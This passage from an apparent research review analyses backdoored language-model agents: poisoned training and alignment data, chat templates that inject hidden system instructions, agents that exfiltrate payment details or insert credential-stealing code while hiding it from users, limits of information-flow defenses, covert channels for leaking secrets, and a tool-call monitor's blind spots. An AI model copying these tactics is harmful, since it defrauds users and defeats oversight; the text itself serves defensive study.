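In the advertising test, the injected instruction asked the model to advertise a particular company. SecAlign cut the backdoored attack's success rate to 50% on Mistral-7B but left it at 100% on the other two models. Yulin Chen and colleagues suggest that SecAlign's training examples happened to resemble advertising requests, and that some property of Mistral-7B also helped. If they are right, a defender might weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger by training against requests an attacker is likely to make. The team did not test this idea, and a 50% success rate would still be disastrous for a payment system.

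The amount of poison mattered more, although reducing it from 2% of the examples to 0.5% made no significant difference. At 0.1%, or about 100 examples, the attack's success rate on an undefended model fell to around 70%, and StruQ lowered it to about 7%. The test covered only one model (Qwen2-7B) and one task (phishing), but it shows that defensive training can largely overwrite a weakly learned backdoor. A company can't rely on that, because a malicious publisher can choose how much poison to use, although someone who only contributes to a public dataset may be limited to a small share.

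In all of these tests, an attack counted as successful if the response text contained the answer to the injected instruction, and there was no harness to refuse a tool call. The malicious instruction was also not hidden in the document, so a separate filter, such as a commercial guardrail, might have caught it before the model read it, but the team did not test one.

An attacker can also weaken a model's resistance to injection without a specific trigger. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned the examples that developers use to align a model with human preferences. Their examples reverse SecAlign's by rewarding the response that obeys an injection in the input. Adding 100 such examples to a set of 1,000 raised the success rate of one ordinary attack on Llama-3-8B by an average of 33 percentage points. Scores on standard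 capability tests barely changed, and two detectors built for related attacks only partly caught the poisoning. A company could find this weakness more easily than a backdoor, because it is always present and ordinary injection tests should reveal it.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

The experiments in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* change only the chat template, not the weights. The altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts the attacker's instructions before the company's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template.

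The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the altered template, with the trigger, with both, and with neither. The template or trigger alone made little difference. With both, the model received hidden instructions to give plausible wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15%. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models tested, answered only one of the 500 questions correctly. Qwen3-4B remained the most accurate, at 68%.

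In another test, the hidden instructions were to put the attacker's web address in the response. On average, the models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model did this without the trigger. The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models, which is unsurprising because all of them execute the template.

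The researchers then tested three of the models as agents in 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as banking and office work, the triggered attack succeeded in 61% of episodes with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. A form of spotlighting that puts delimiters around untrusted data made no measurable difference.

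The other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, tested whether the agent would choose a malicious tool. It supplied three defenses.

| Condition | Mistral-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template, no trigger | 1.7% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Altered template and trigger, no defense | 83.0% | 33.5% | 15.8% |
| With delimiters | 78.7% | 29.5% | 11.5% |
| With a warning | 36.2% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
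| With a repeated request | 82.0% | 32.5% | 16.3% |

Only the warning had a large effect, and only on Mistral-8B. But it also stopped that agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks, even when there was no attack.

The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B often chose the malicious tool even with the original template, so the attack roughly doubled a rate that was already high. The researchers attribute Qwen3-8B's low rates to the way it reasons before acting, and say this is not a safety property. In about 46% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo, its reasoning addressed only the user's task and ignored the hidden instructions. In another 28%, it reached its length limit before acting. Qwen3-8B also received less detailed attack instructions than the other models. Ignoring an attacker's instructions is useful whatever the cause, but nobody designed the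 model to do it, and a better-written attack might succeed.

The researchers also ran two demonstrations with widely used agent software. In one, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, it sent the customer's name, address and fake card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase and reported success. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger. In the other demonstration, a coding agent added a credential-stealing script to a web application and did not mention it when explaining its changes.

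Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not flag the altered files. Its scanners look for malware, unsafe file formats and known software vulnerabilities, and a template is plain text with ordinary template commands. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, told them that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

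This attack differs from a weight backdoor because the model itself has not been tampered with and follows instructions that appear to come from its operator. It is also much easier to remedy, because replacing the template removes the attack completely. Anyone can compare a downloaded template with the original developer's version, and the researchers released a tool for doing so. Companies often customize templates for good reasons, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack, and an attacker could hide the added lines from an automated scanner. But as of April 2026, the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which is few enough for people to review. Unlike a weight backdoor, this attack also puts hidden instructions in the text the model receives, so a company could find them by logging that text in full.

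### Why the defenses miss both attacks

These defenses either change how untrusted text reaches the model or train the model to rank some instructions above others. In both sets of experiments, the attacker had a more powerful position.

A malicious template puts its instructions in the system prompt, which models generally treat as the highest authority. Delimiters around an invoice don't affect those instructions, and repeating the user's request only adds a lower-ranked message. Training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy could even make the attack more reliable, because the model learns to prioritize the system prompt. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports higher success rates on models that follow instructions better, but notes that it has not shown a causal link.

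A model with a fine-tuned backdoor has in effect learned an exception to the hierarchy. SecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in data, but the backdoor makes it follow them when the trigger is present. None of SecAlign's training examples contains the trigger, so the training never directly penalizes the exception. The formula also measures change from the starting model, which here is the poisoned one, and nothing in it pushes the model away from bad behavior that the examples don't cover.

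The defender in these experiments had the advantage of training the model last. With the right examples, that training could probably have removed the backdoor, but choosing them would have required knowing the trigger. The defender trained on ordinary injections instead, and this training generalized only when the backdoor was weak or the attacker's request resembled the training examples. A company that downloads a finished model from a malicious publisher may not have the defender's advantage, because the publisher trained last.

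Even a perfect ranking of instructions would not stop a backdoor that activates on a certain date, since it needs no injected instruction.

### Whether larger models would resist

Yulin Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models larger than about 8 billion parameters, and there seems to be no published replication on larger ones. The most relevant evidence on size comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, although their models were smaller still, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained these models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker did not have to inject anything.

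The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered request and counted how often it issued the attacker's command at least once. The rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was instead a rare string planted in text the agent read, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 attempts is reasonable because a real agent may meet a common trigger many times, but it gives higher rates than measuring single attempts would.

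The clean training included a stage of preference training that used the same method as SecAlign, but with examples about general safety instead of injection. The largest model's backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of requests before this stage and 91.3% after it. This suggests that preference training leaves a backdoor largely intact when the training examples are unrelated to the trigger, though SecAlign itself was not tested.

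The same model was still somewhat vulnerable when the attacker had poisoned only 0.0005% of the text, so StruQ's success at 0.1% doesn't establish a safe level of poisoning. The percentages aren't directly comparable, however, because 0.1% was about 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the web text but only about 100 examples in the StruQ test.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), which proposes a defense for fine-tuned models, suggests that larger models are more susceptible to a trigger because they are better at recognizing it. It also suggests that training on more text weakens the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples. The leading commercial models are probably far larger than those in the fine-tuning experiments and trained on more text, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

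### Defenses designed for backdoors

StruQ, SecAlign and the prompt-based defenses were not designed to contain a hostile model. The researchers who attacked them chose the triggers and the poisoned data, while the defenses stayed fixed. A fairer test would let the defender adapt, or at least use methods designed for backdoors, though those methods have had mixed results.

Yulin Chen and colleagues tried two filters that search for unnatural text, one to remove poisoned training examples and one to remove triggers. Neither looked promising, because the poisoned examples scored as more natural than the clean ones and the trigger hardly changed the score. They also tried fine-mixing, which replaces some of the suspect model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result on clean data. This eliminated the phishing attack on Llama3-8B, but the attack still succeeded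 37% of the time on Mistral-7B and 71% on Qwen2-7B. On the advertising task, the attack succeeded 50% to 92% of the time. Fine-mixing also requires a clean copy of the original model, which a company that downloads a stranger's model may not have.

Further training on clean data helps even less. Li and colleagues trained a backdoored database agent on up to 3,000 clean examples, and the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same outcome for BadAgent, one of the earliest backdoor attacks on agents.

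The most successful defense was Li and colleagues' ReAgent, which has the suspect agent check itself. At each step, the agent judges whether its action matches its stated reasoning. After finishing the task, it infers from that reasoning what the user asked for and compares this with the actual request. The first check is likely to catch a backdoor that appears only in the agent's actions, and the second is likely to catch one that also appears in its reasoning.

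Across three kinds of task and three models, ReAgent missed between 2% and 48% of malicious actions and wrongly flagged between 3% and 24% of legitimate behavior. When the agent instead rephrased the user's request before starting, between 46% and 99% of malicious actions went undetected. In a further test on GPT-4o, a more capable model, ReAgent missed 12% of malicious actions and wrongly flagged 6% of legitimate behavior.

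These are good results for a check that runs on the compromised model, but the attacks were based on earlier studies and did not target ReAgent. A publisher who expected such a check could train the model to give it false answers. Running the comparisons on a separate, trusted model would reduce this risk. The comparison with the user's request also happens only after the task is finished, which is too late to stop the accounts assistant from sending the money.

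ReAgent also struggles when the malicious action fits the request. A shopping agent that always chooses the attacker's preferred brand still buys the kind of product the user wanted. If someone tells the accounts assistant to pay every bill that is due, an extra payment to an approved supplier may look consistent with the request unless something outside the model checks it against the invoices.

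## Why formal guarantees against injection depend on a trusted model

Training and prompting leave the final decision to the model, so a backdoor can override them. Information-flow control gives the decision to ordinary software, which checks the labels on the data before carrying out a tool call. This makes certain attacks provably impossible, however persuasive the injected text is, but the proofs don't cover malicious weights. When an attacker controls the model, most of the protection against unauthorized actions disappears, though the protection of secrets can largely survive if the company chooses a strict enough policy.

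### How labels restrict an agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system on which Microsoft researchers have since built several others. Fides gives each piece of data an integrity label, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read the data.

For the accounts assistant, the finance manager's request and the company's own supplier records would be trusted, and an invoice would be untrusted because an outsider wrote it. Suppose that finance staff and the auditor may read the supplier records, and that finance staff and the supplier may read the invoice. If the agent combines the two, their labels combine as well. Writing ⊔ for "combined with",

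T ⊔ U = U

{finance, auditor} ⊔ {finance, supplier} = {finance}.

One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's response, so Fides gives each response the combined label of everything in the context. Once the model has read an untrusted invoice, Fides treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, even text that has nothing to do with the invoice.

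Before each tool call, Fides compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones:

- The integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and the relevant arguments are trusted.
- The confidentiality policy permits a tool to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

If a line in an invoice causes the model to request a payment to the wrong firm, the integrity policy blocks the request because it is untrusted. The confidentiality policy blocks the model from sending supplier records to an outsider if the line instructs it to do so.

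A company can require tools that send data to satisfy both policies, or just either one. Accepting either is convenient when people want to share confidential data with someone new. If a finance manager tells the assistant to send a report to a new consultant, the consultant isn't yet a permitted reader, but no outside text has influenced the request, so the software treats the release as intended and allows it. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

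Applied strictly, the integrity policy would make the accounts assistant useless, since it has to read invoices before it pays them. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables. The planner receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. A second, quarantined model with no tools can read the invoice and put its answer in another variable. The planner may also read a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no, which limits the influence of the untrusted text to one bit. Because its context stays trusted, the planner can still order payments.

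### What Fides and FLOWSH achieved

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against Fides or the simpler agents they tested.

The policy checks left more tasks unfinished. On the banking tasks, they cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5%. Fides completed 52.5% with checks, because hiding untrusted data kept more actions available. Many of the failures were unavoidable under the policy, since the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Averaged over all four kinds of task, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent when both had to obey the policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points.

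*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the shell, the command line through which coding agents do most of their work. Shell commands are hard to judge in advance because even a short one can start other programs. FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until they pass the policy check or a person approves them. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. File labels persist between sessions, and commands can't change them.

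The researchers tested GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks. They compared FLOWSH with an unrestricted sandbox in which a person had to approve every action the sandbox could not guarantee was safe. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. The model completed 88% of the office runs with FLOWSH and 96% with the unrestricted sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, it completed 68% with FLOWSH and 78% with the unrestricted sandbox.

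In another test, with nobody available to approve anything, FLOWSH stopped all 40 attacks that reached a model, whereas all 51 succeeded in the unrestricted sandbox. But FLOWSH completed only 59% of the ordinary office runs, compared with 94% for the sandbox.

### The assumption that the model is trusted

Costa and colleagues explicitly base their guarantees on the assumption that the agent's configuration, including its models, is "trusted and public". Kim and colleagues do the same, assuming that it is "trusted and known to the adversary".

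The second half of each phrase means that stolen weights do not weaken the guarantee. However well a thief words an injection, the text still carries an untrusted label and the policy still blocks the action. The guarantee does not extend to altered weights, because the model would no longer be trustworthy.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for Prudentia, which builds on Fides and relies a little more on the model being trustworthy. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid needless violations. It also lets the planner request the user's endorsement of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. In the paper's example, a user endorses an email listing ten tasks instead of approving ten actions one by one. A backdoored planner could request the same endorsement and then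 take an eleventh action that the email never mentioned.

Trusting the model may be reasonable for a company that rents it from a major developer, but it is much harder to justify for a specialized model downloaded from a stranger. Yet even attempts to define agent security in general tend to overlook the weights. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces all threats to untrusted data and untrusted tools, which leaves out backdoored models.

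One of their four requirements, judgment integrity, comes close to covering it. In words, it demands that an agent's decisions follow from the user's objectives, which would rule out a backdoor. The formula is narrower:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data the agent must read, and δ any irrelevant text that an attacker adds. A model trained to favor one supplier after a certain date satisfies the formula if it favors that supplier with or without the added text.

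Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also defines security by comparison with a model that resists injection. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor as the agent being tested, but its model never obeys untrusted content. The tested agent is secure if it has no leaks that the reference lacks. Dongol proves, under some conditions on the model's behavior, that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses its vulnerable tools the first time it reads untrusted data. But a model that steals data on a certain date doesn't need to obey any untrusted content. Such a model seemingly could even serve as the reference, and then its theft would not count as a new leak.

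### A proof that holds for any model

The exception is *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), whose main theorem does not require an honest model. The paper defines a small programming language for agents and proves the language's security properties in the proof checker Lean. The proof represents the model as a probability distribution over responses and assumes nothing about what code those responses contain, so it also covers a hostile model.

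The formal guarantees against injection are a form of noninterference. For integrity, this means that if the same agent runs twice on inputs that differ only in their untrusted data, every trusted result must have the same probability in both runs, apart from differences in whether a run finishes. But both runs use the same model. If that model makes an extra payment on a certain date, it does so in both runs regardless of the untrusted data, so the theorem holds even though the company loses the money.

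The same theorem is much more useful for protecting secrets. Here the two runs differ only in a secret, such as the company's bank balance, and the theorem guarantees that their public results have the same probabilities. An outsider who sees only those results learns nothing about the balance, even if the model was designed to reveal it. Information can still leak only through whether the run finishes.

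This difference between integrity and confidentiality also applies to systems like Fides and FLOWSH, though with weaker guarantees. Integrity labels describe who could have influenced a decision, except for whoever trained the model. Reader sets describe where data may go, regardless of why the model sends it.

### The accounts assistant under both labels

None of these papers works through a backdoored model step by step. The analysis that follows is an extension of their published rules, with the weights treated as one more input that has a label of its own:

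label of a tool call = label of the request ⊔ labels of the data read ⊔ label of the weights.

Fides does not label the model's weights. This is equivalent to labeling them trusted and readable by everyone, because combining that label with any other leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose an attacker has put a backdoor in the assistant's planner, a model whose weights the system labels trusted. The finance manager asks the assistant to pay the day's bills. The planner has read the request, the date from the company's clock and the supplier records, all of which are trusted. It has not opened the variables that hold the invoices. The date activates the backdoor, and the planner requests an extra payment to an approved supplier and an upload of the supplier records to an outside server.

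The payment passes the integrity check because everything the planner has read is trusted. The upload passes it for the same reason, but fails the confidentiality check because the server's owner isn't a permitted reader. A policy that requires an action to pass only one of the two checks therefore lets the records out. The software treats the release as one that no outsider could have prompted. No outsider could have done so through the data, but an attacker who controls the model's weights could have.

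Better isolation makes a backdoored planner more dangerous. An ordinary agent would have read the invoices directly, which would have made its context untrusted. Fides keeps the planner's context trusted so that the planner can continue working, but this also lets a backdoored planner keep the same powers.

The test results for Fides include a harmless version of the problem. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was hidden as untrusted data. Because the agent had not read the description, its context was still trusted and the policy allowed the change. Costa and colleagues count this as a task that the policy should have blocked. The policy check does not distinguish hasty decisions from sound ones,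 and it would not detect a malicious one either.

If the weights are labeled untrusted, every tool call is untrusted, whatever the planner has read. The integrity policy then blocks the extra payment along with every legitimate one. The assistant can still read invoices, compare them with the records and report to the finance manager, who must approve or make each payment.

The confidentiality policy works as before. If anyone may read the weights, adding the weights' label doesn't change the reader sets, so the supplier records can still go only to finance staff and the auditor. The upload now fails both checks.

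| Action by the assistant | Policy | Weights trusted | Weights untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a genuine bill | Integrity | Allowed | Blocked |
| Make the backdoor's extra payment | Integrity | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send supplier records to an outsider | Integrity or confidentiality | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send supplier records to an outsider | Confidentiality | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send supplier records to the auditor | Confidentiality | Allowed | Allowed |

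Kim and colleagues partly reach this conclusion, suggesting that FLOWSH could constrain backdoors if the company removed the exception that lets confidential data out of a trusted context. This would stop the upload but not affect actions that depend on integrity alone, so a backdoored coding agent in a trusted context could still overwrite a protected script that runs automatically later. Labeling the weights untrusted would block both the upload and the overwrite.

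They expect the stricter policy to require more approvals and finish fewer tasks, but they did not measure this. Their other results give a rough idea of the effect. Without an approver, FLOWSH completed all 15 office runs that used trusted, confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined confidential with untrusted data. Labeling the weights untrusted would put the first group under the same restrictions as the second. With an ideal approver, FLOWSH completed 21 of those 27, with about 2.5 approvals for each. The two groups' tasks were not identical, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

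Having a person approve each payment might be manageable for the accounts assistant, which makes at most 20 a day. Approving each command would be much harder for a coding agent that runs hundreds. The company could instead test the model and relabel its weights as trusted, but then the guarantee would be only as reliable as the test.

### What a 0% attack success rate says about backdoors

The FLOWSH experiments used a stronger attacker than most injection tests do. Once a malicious instruction appeared in the model's input, the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output. Kim and colleagues call this a Byzantine adversary and use it to measure the defense separately from the model's own resistance to injection.

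From that point on, the model is as hostile as any backdoored one. The result suggests that FLOWSH would also contain a model whose backdoor is triggered by untrusted text. This includes the backdoor Yulin Chen and colleagues used to defeat SecAlign, since its trigger was in a document. SecAlign depended on changing the model's behavior, whereas FLOWSH only requires the document to be identified as untrusted.

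The test provides much weaker evidence about other triggers, because in it the attacker gains control only after the context has become untrusted. A date, a phrase in the user's request or a file in the company's records could activate a backdoor while the context is still trusted. FLOWSH would then permit the writes to protected files and the uploads of confidential data that it blocked in the test.

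The attacker also had no control over what the model did earlier. A backdoored model could prepare an attack while in a trusted context, for example by writing a harmful script that FLOWSH then labels as trusted. Because file labels persist, another agent might later run the script with full privileges, even if that agent's own model has no backdoor.

The range of attacks was narrow, too. The 40 runs came from 19 attack cases, of which 11 tried to overwrite a protected file and eight tried to send confidential data to the attacker's server. These are sensible goals for an injection, but none of the attacks tried to leak a secret gradually through permitted actions, which is a more natural approach for someone who controls the model for months.

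### Which design patterns bound a corrupt planner

An agent can also be limited by design without labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted input can't trigger a consequential action. The patterns were intended for honest models, but some also restrict a dishonest one, depending on whether it is the planner or only reads data for the planner.

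| Pattern | How it works | If the planner is corrupt | If only the reader of data is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Limited to the list | No separate reader |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it sees untrusted data | Not limited, unless something independent checks the plan | Can't add tool calls, but can alter the data they use |
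| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Not limited, unless something independent checks the program | Can't change the program, but can alter its data |
| Two models (dual LLM) | A planner has tools but sees no untrusted data; a reader sees the data but has no tools | Not limited | Can return false information only |
| Map-reduce | Separate copies of a model each read one document and return a restricted answer | No planner to corrupt if ordinary code combines the answers | Limited to wrong answers, possibly on every document |
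| Context minimization | The software removes the user's text before the model writes its reply | Not limited | Not limited |

The action selector is the safest choice for a suspect model. The accounts assistant might only be able to pay an invoice, hold it or refer it to a person, with the payment software taking the payee and amount from the company's purchase order. A backdoored model could still pay an invoice it should have held, but it could not invent a payee. This works only if the list of actions is short and ordinary software fills in the details. A "send an email" action would restrict very little if the model wrote the address and the text.

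Plan-then-execute protects against injection because the plan already exists when the malicious text arrives. If an attacker controls the planner, the plan itself can include the theft, though another party can still inspect the plan before it runs. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend an optional verifier to do this, which could be a person, a set of rules or another model. They suggest that a model verifier have a different prompt, persona or underlying model from the planner's. Of these, only a different underlying model would help against a backdoor in the weights.

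Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the executor, the component that carries out the plan, only the tool it needs for the current step. An executor adding up a bill, for instance, should not be able to send email. This restricts a corrupt executor but not a corrupt planner, which can add an email step to the plan. They note that the executor can be a smaller and cheaper model than the planner. A company that trusts only one of its two models could therefore use that one to plan and confine the other to single steps.

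The same reasoning applies to designs with two models. If the company uses the suspect model only as a quarantined reader, it can at most misreport what an invoice contains. A false amount could still lead an uncompromised planner to overpay, but the reader can't move money by itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example in which copies of a model each decide whether one file is an invoice. A malicious file can affect only the copy that reads it, but a backdoor could make every copy answer wrongly.

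Using the same weights for both roles loses most of this benefit. Costa and colleagues did so in most of their experiments with Fides, which is sensible when the model is trusted. If the model is backdoored, the reader could detect a trigger in an invoice and pass it on through a series of yes-or-no answers. A planner with the same backdoor could recognize the pattern, while one without it would receive only wrong answers. The one-bit limit in Fides makes it hard for an attacker to pass persuasive text to the planner, but a backdoored planner needs only a signal that the trigger is present. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

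### Leaking secrets through permitted actions

Someone who controls the model can still get data out under a strict confidentiality policy. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. A company that gives its records to a downloaded model is in the same position.

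A program can leak private data even when the obvious routes, such as files and messages, are blocked. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode private data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A program can also signal by changing how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can observe. Lampson called such routes covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. Total isolation would close all of these routes, but a program that can't call any other program is rarely useful.

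Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, a property that covers data moving directly from one place to another but not information implied by the agent's choices. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are two possible states of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and that g is the effect of one sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to look the same to an outsider, but the agent may choose different sequences in the two cases.

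For example, an assistant might pay a supplier on Monday when the company's bank balance is high and on Tuesday when it is low. The payment contains nothing secret, but a supplier who knows this rule still learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues also leave out timing and the size of network messages. They argue that a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

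This is a reasonable compromise for an honest model, which has no motive to encode secrets in its choices. An attacker who trains the model can supply both the motive and the code. The amount that leaks depends on how many options the model has. A free choice among n options can carry log₂ n bits, so a choice among 16 allowed actions can carry 4 bits. A 256-bit encryption key would take

256 ÷ 4 = 64 choices.

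If the accounts assistant had access to such a key and made one such choice with each payment, it could finish leaking the key on the fourth working day. Cutting the options from 16 to two would slow the leak but not prevent it. Each choice would then carry one bit, and the leak would take 13 working days.

These are upper limits because the attacker must see the choices, and a supplier normally sees only its own payments. Legitimate work also determines many of these choices, since some bills are urgent and others are not ready to pay. The model would have to encode the key accurately over several days without making a mistake that someone notices. That is harder than adding one tool call, as the backdoored models in *SilentCall* did, and neither Lampson nor Costa and colleagues tested a model that could do it.

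Leaks in the control software itself can be faster. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL, which lets the planner write a program and then tracks the data inside it. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a flag and clears it only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret if the program clears it, but not if the program skips that step. When the balance is high, the flag therefore stays public, and the program can use it to decide whether to email an outsider.

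The second leak comes from a loop that reruns a program after the security policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL does not track what happens in the loop, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Enough attempts can reveal the entire secret. An uncompromised planner is unlikely to write programs like these, but a backdoored one could write them to leak secrets.

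FLOWSH is stricter about network traffic. It treats even a request to read a web page as sending data, because the address can contain a secret. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had read-only web access and used it to write to a public wiki. After a command has read confidential data, FLOWSH can stop it from contacting anyone who isn't a permitted reader, but only if the usual exception for trusted contexts is removed. A permitted reader working with the attacker could still receive whatever the model sent.

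Lampson's remedy was to let the customer, instead of the program, determine everything that goes into such a channel. The accounts assistant's payment software could do this by copying each amount from the purchase order and sending each payment on its due date. The model would then control neither the amount nor the timing, and could convey information only through its decision to pay or hold a bill.

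When removing a choice would make the agent useless, Lampson suggested limiting how much the channel can carry. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) shows that this may not limit the damage, because a sender that understands which facts matter can use its few bits to send the most harmful one. Limiting capacity protects a 256-bit key well, because a handful of its bits are of little use, but it does not protect a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a borrower is likely to default.

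Schroeder de Witt considers capable agents that work out for themselves what to reveal. A backdoored model does not need that ability, because the attacker can choose during training which question it will answer. If a competitor wanted to know whether the company was about to run out of cash, the assistant could signal the answer by putting a single bill on hold.

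## Experiments on checks outside the model

Any monitor would probably miss a signal as faint as one delayed bill, but the backdoored agents that researchers have built so far are less subtle. They steal data with an extra tool call, which software outside the model can read before it runs. In one experiment, a small monitor that read these calls caught every theft. In another, two commercial-style guardrail products screened a different part of the traffic, so they could not stop the data from leaving.

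### What SilentCall looks like from outside

The date-triggered agents in *SilentCall* stole credentials on almost every triggered request without mentioning it in their replies. Those tests used standard settings, where the model always picks the most likely next word fragment. Pallakonda and colleagues then raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Even at the highest temperature tested, fewer than 0.4% of replies revealed the theft.

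The tool log was only slightly more revealing. In 95% to 97% of thefts at standard settings, the malicious call came alongside the one the user had requested, so anyone skimming the log would have seen the action they expected. Many users won't check the log at all. The researchers describe a user who reviews each call at first, switches to automatic approval after a run of correct results, and then reads only the agent's summaries. Users have probably stopped reviewing calls by the time a date trigger activates.

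A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data may not notice the backdoor either. Across 161 further training runs, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean examples gave no protection. The training loss, the usual measure of how well training is going, did not indicate how strongly the backdoor had taken hold. Four runs ended with almost identical losses, but the resulting models stole credentials on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

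### A monitor in two stages

The monitor separately assesses whether a call is dangerous in itself and whether the user's request justifies it. A classifier with 66 million parameters, tiny by current standards, rates the call alone as safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that also receives the conversation and assesses whether the call serves the user's request. Neither stage needs the suspect model's weights, so anyone who runs an agent can use the monitor.

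The researchers tested it on 10,007 shell commands, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 malicious.

| Configuration | Thefts caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

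The delays would be shorter in ordinary use. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, so the classifier sent 43% of all calls to the judge. With an uncompromised agent, it would send only its false alarms, about 16% of calls, and the average delay with the recommended judge would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

The choice of judge matters more than the table shows. The smallest judge cleared two thefts that the classifier had flagged, so detection was slightly worse with it than with no judge. In one of those cases, it wrote that the call did not involve credentials or an outside destination, when it involved both. The recommended judge once blocked a theft correctly but cited a destination that did not appear in the call. An investigator should therefore treat a judge's verdict as a reason to look at the call, and not rely on its explanation. Results also depend on the settings,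 and an earlier run with more random output had a lower detection rate (73%) and a higher false-positive rate (29%).

### One theft, 3,181 times

Every malicious call in the test carried the same payload, and only the surrounding conversations differed. The 100% detection rate therefore measures how consistently the monitor catches one particular theft, not how many other kinds it would catch. Pallakonda and colleagues also make this point and decline to give a confidence interval.

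The classifier reads only the call, and the calls varied so little that all 3,181 thefts got the same score to four decimal places, 0.9969 out of 1. A cut-off of 0.99 would have caught all of them, and a cut-off of 0.999 none. One legitimate command scored higher than every theft, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups perfectly.

This theft was also fairly easy to recognize. None of the classifier's training examples contained the payload, but their labeling rules listed credential theft as critical. The examples covered shell commands, file operations and emails. The researchers did not test anything like an extra payment to an approved supplier, which would look quite different.

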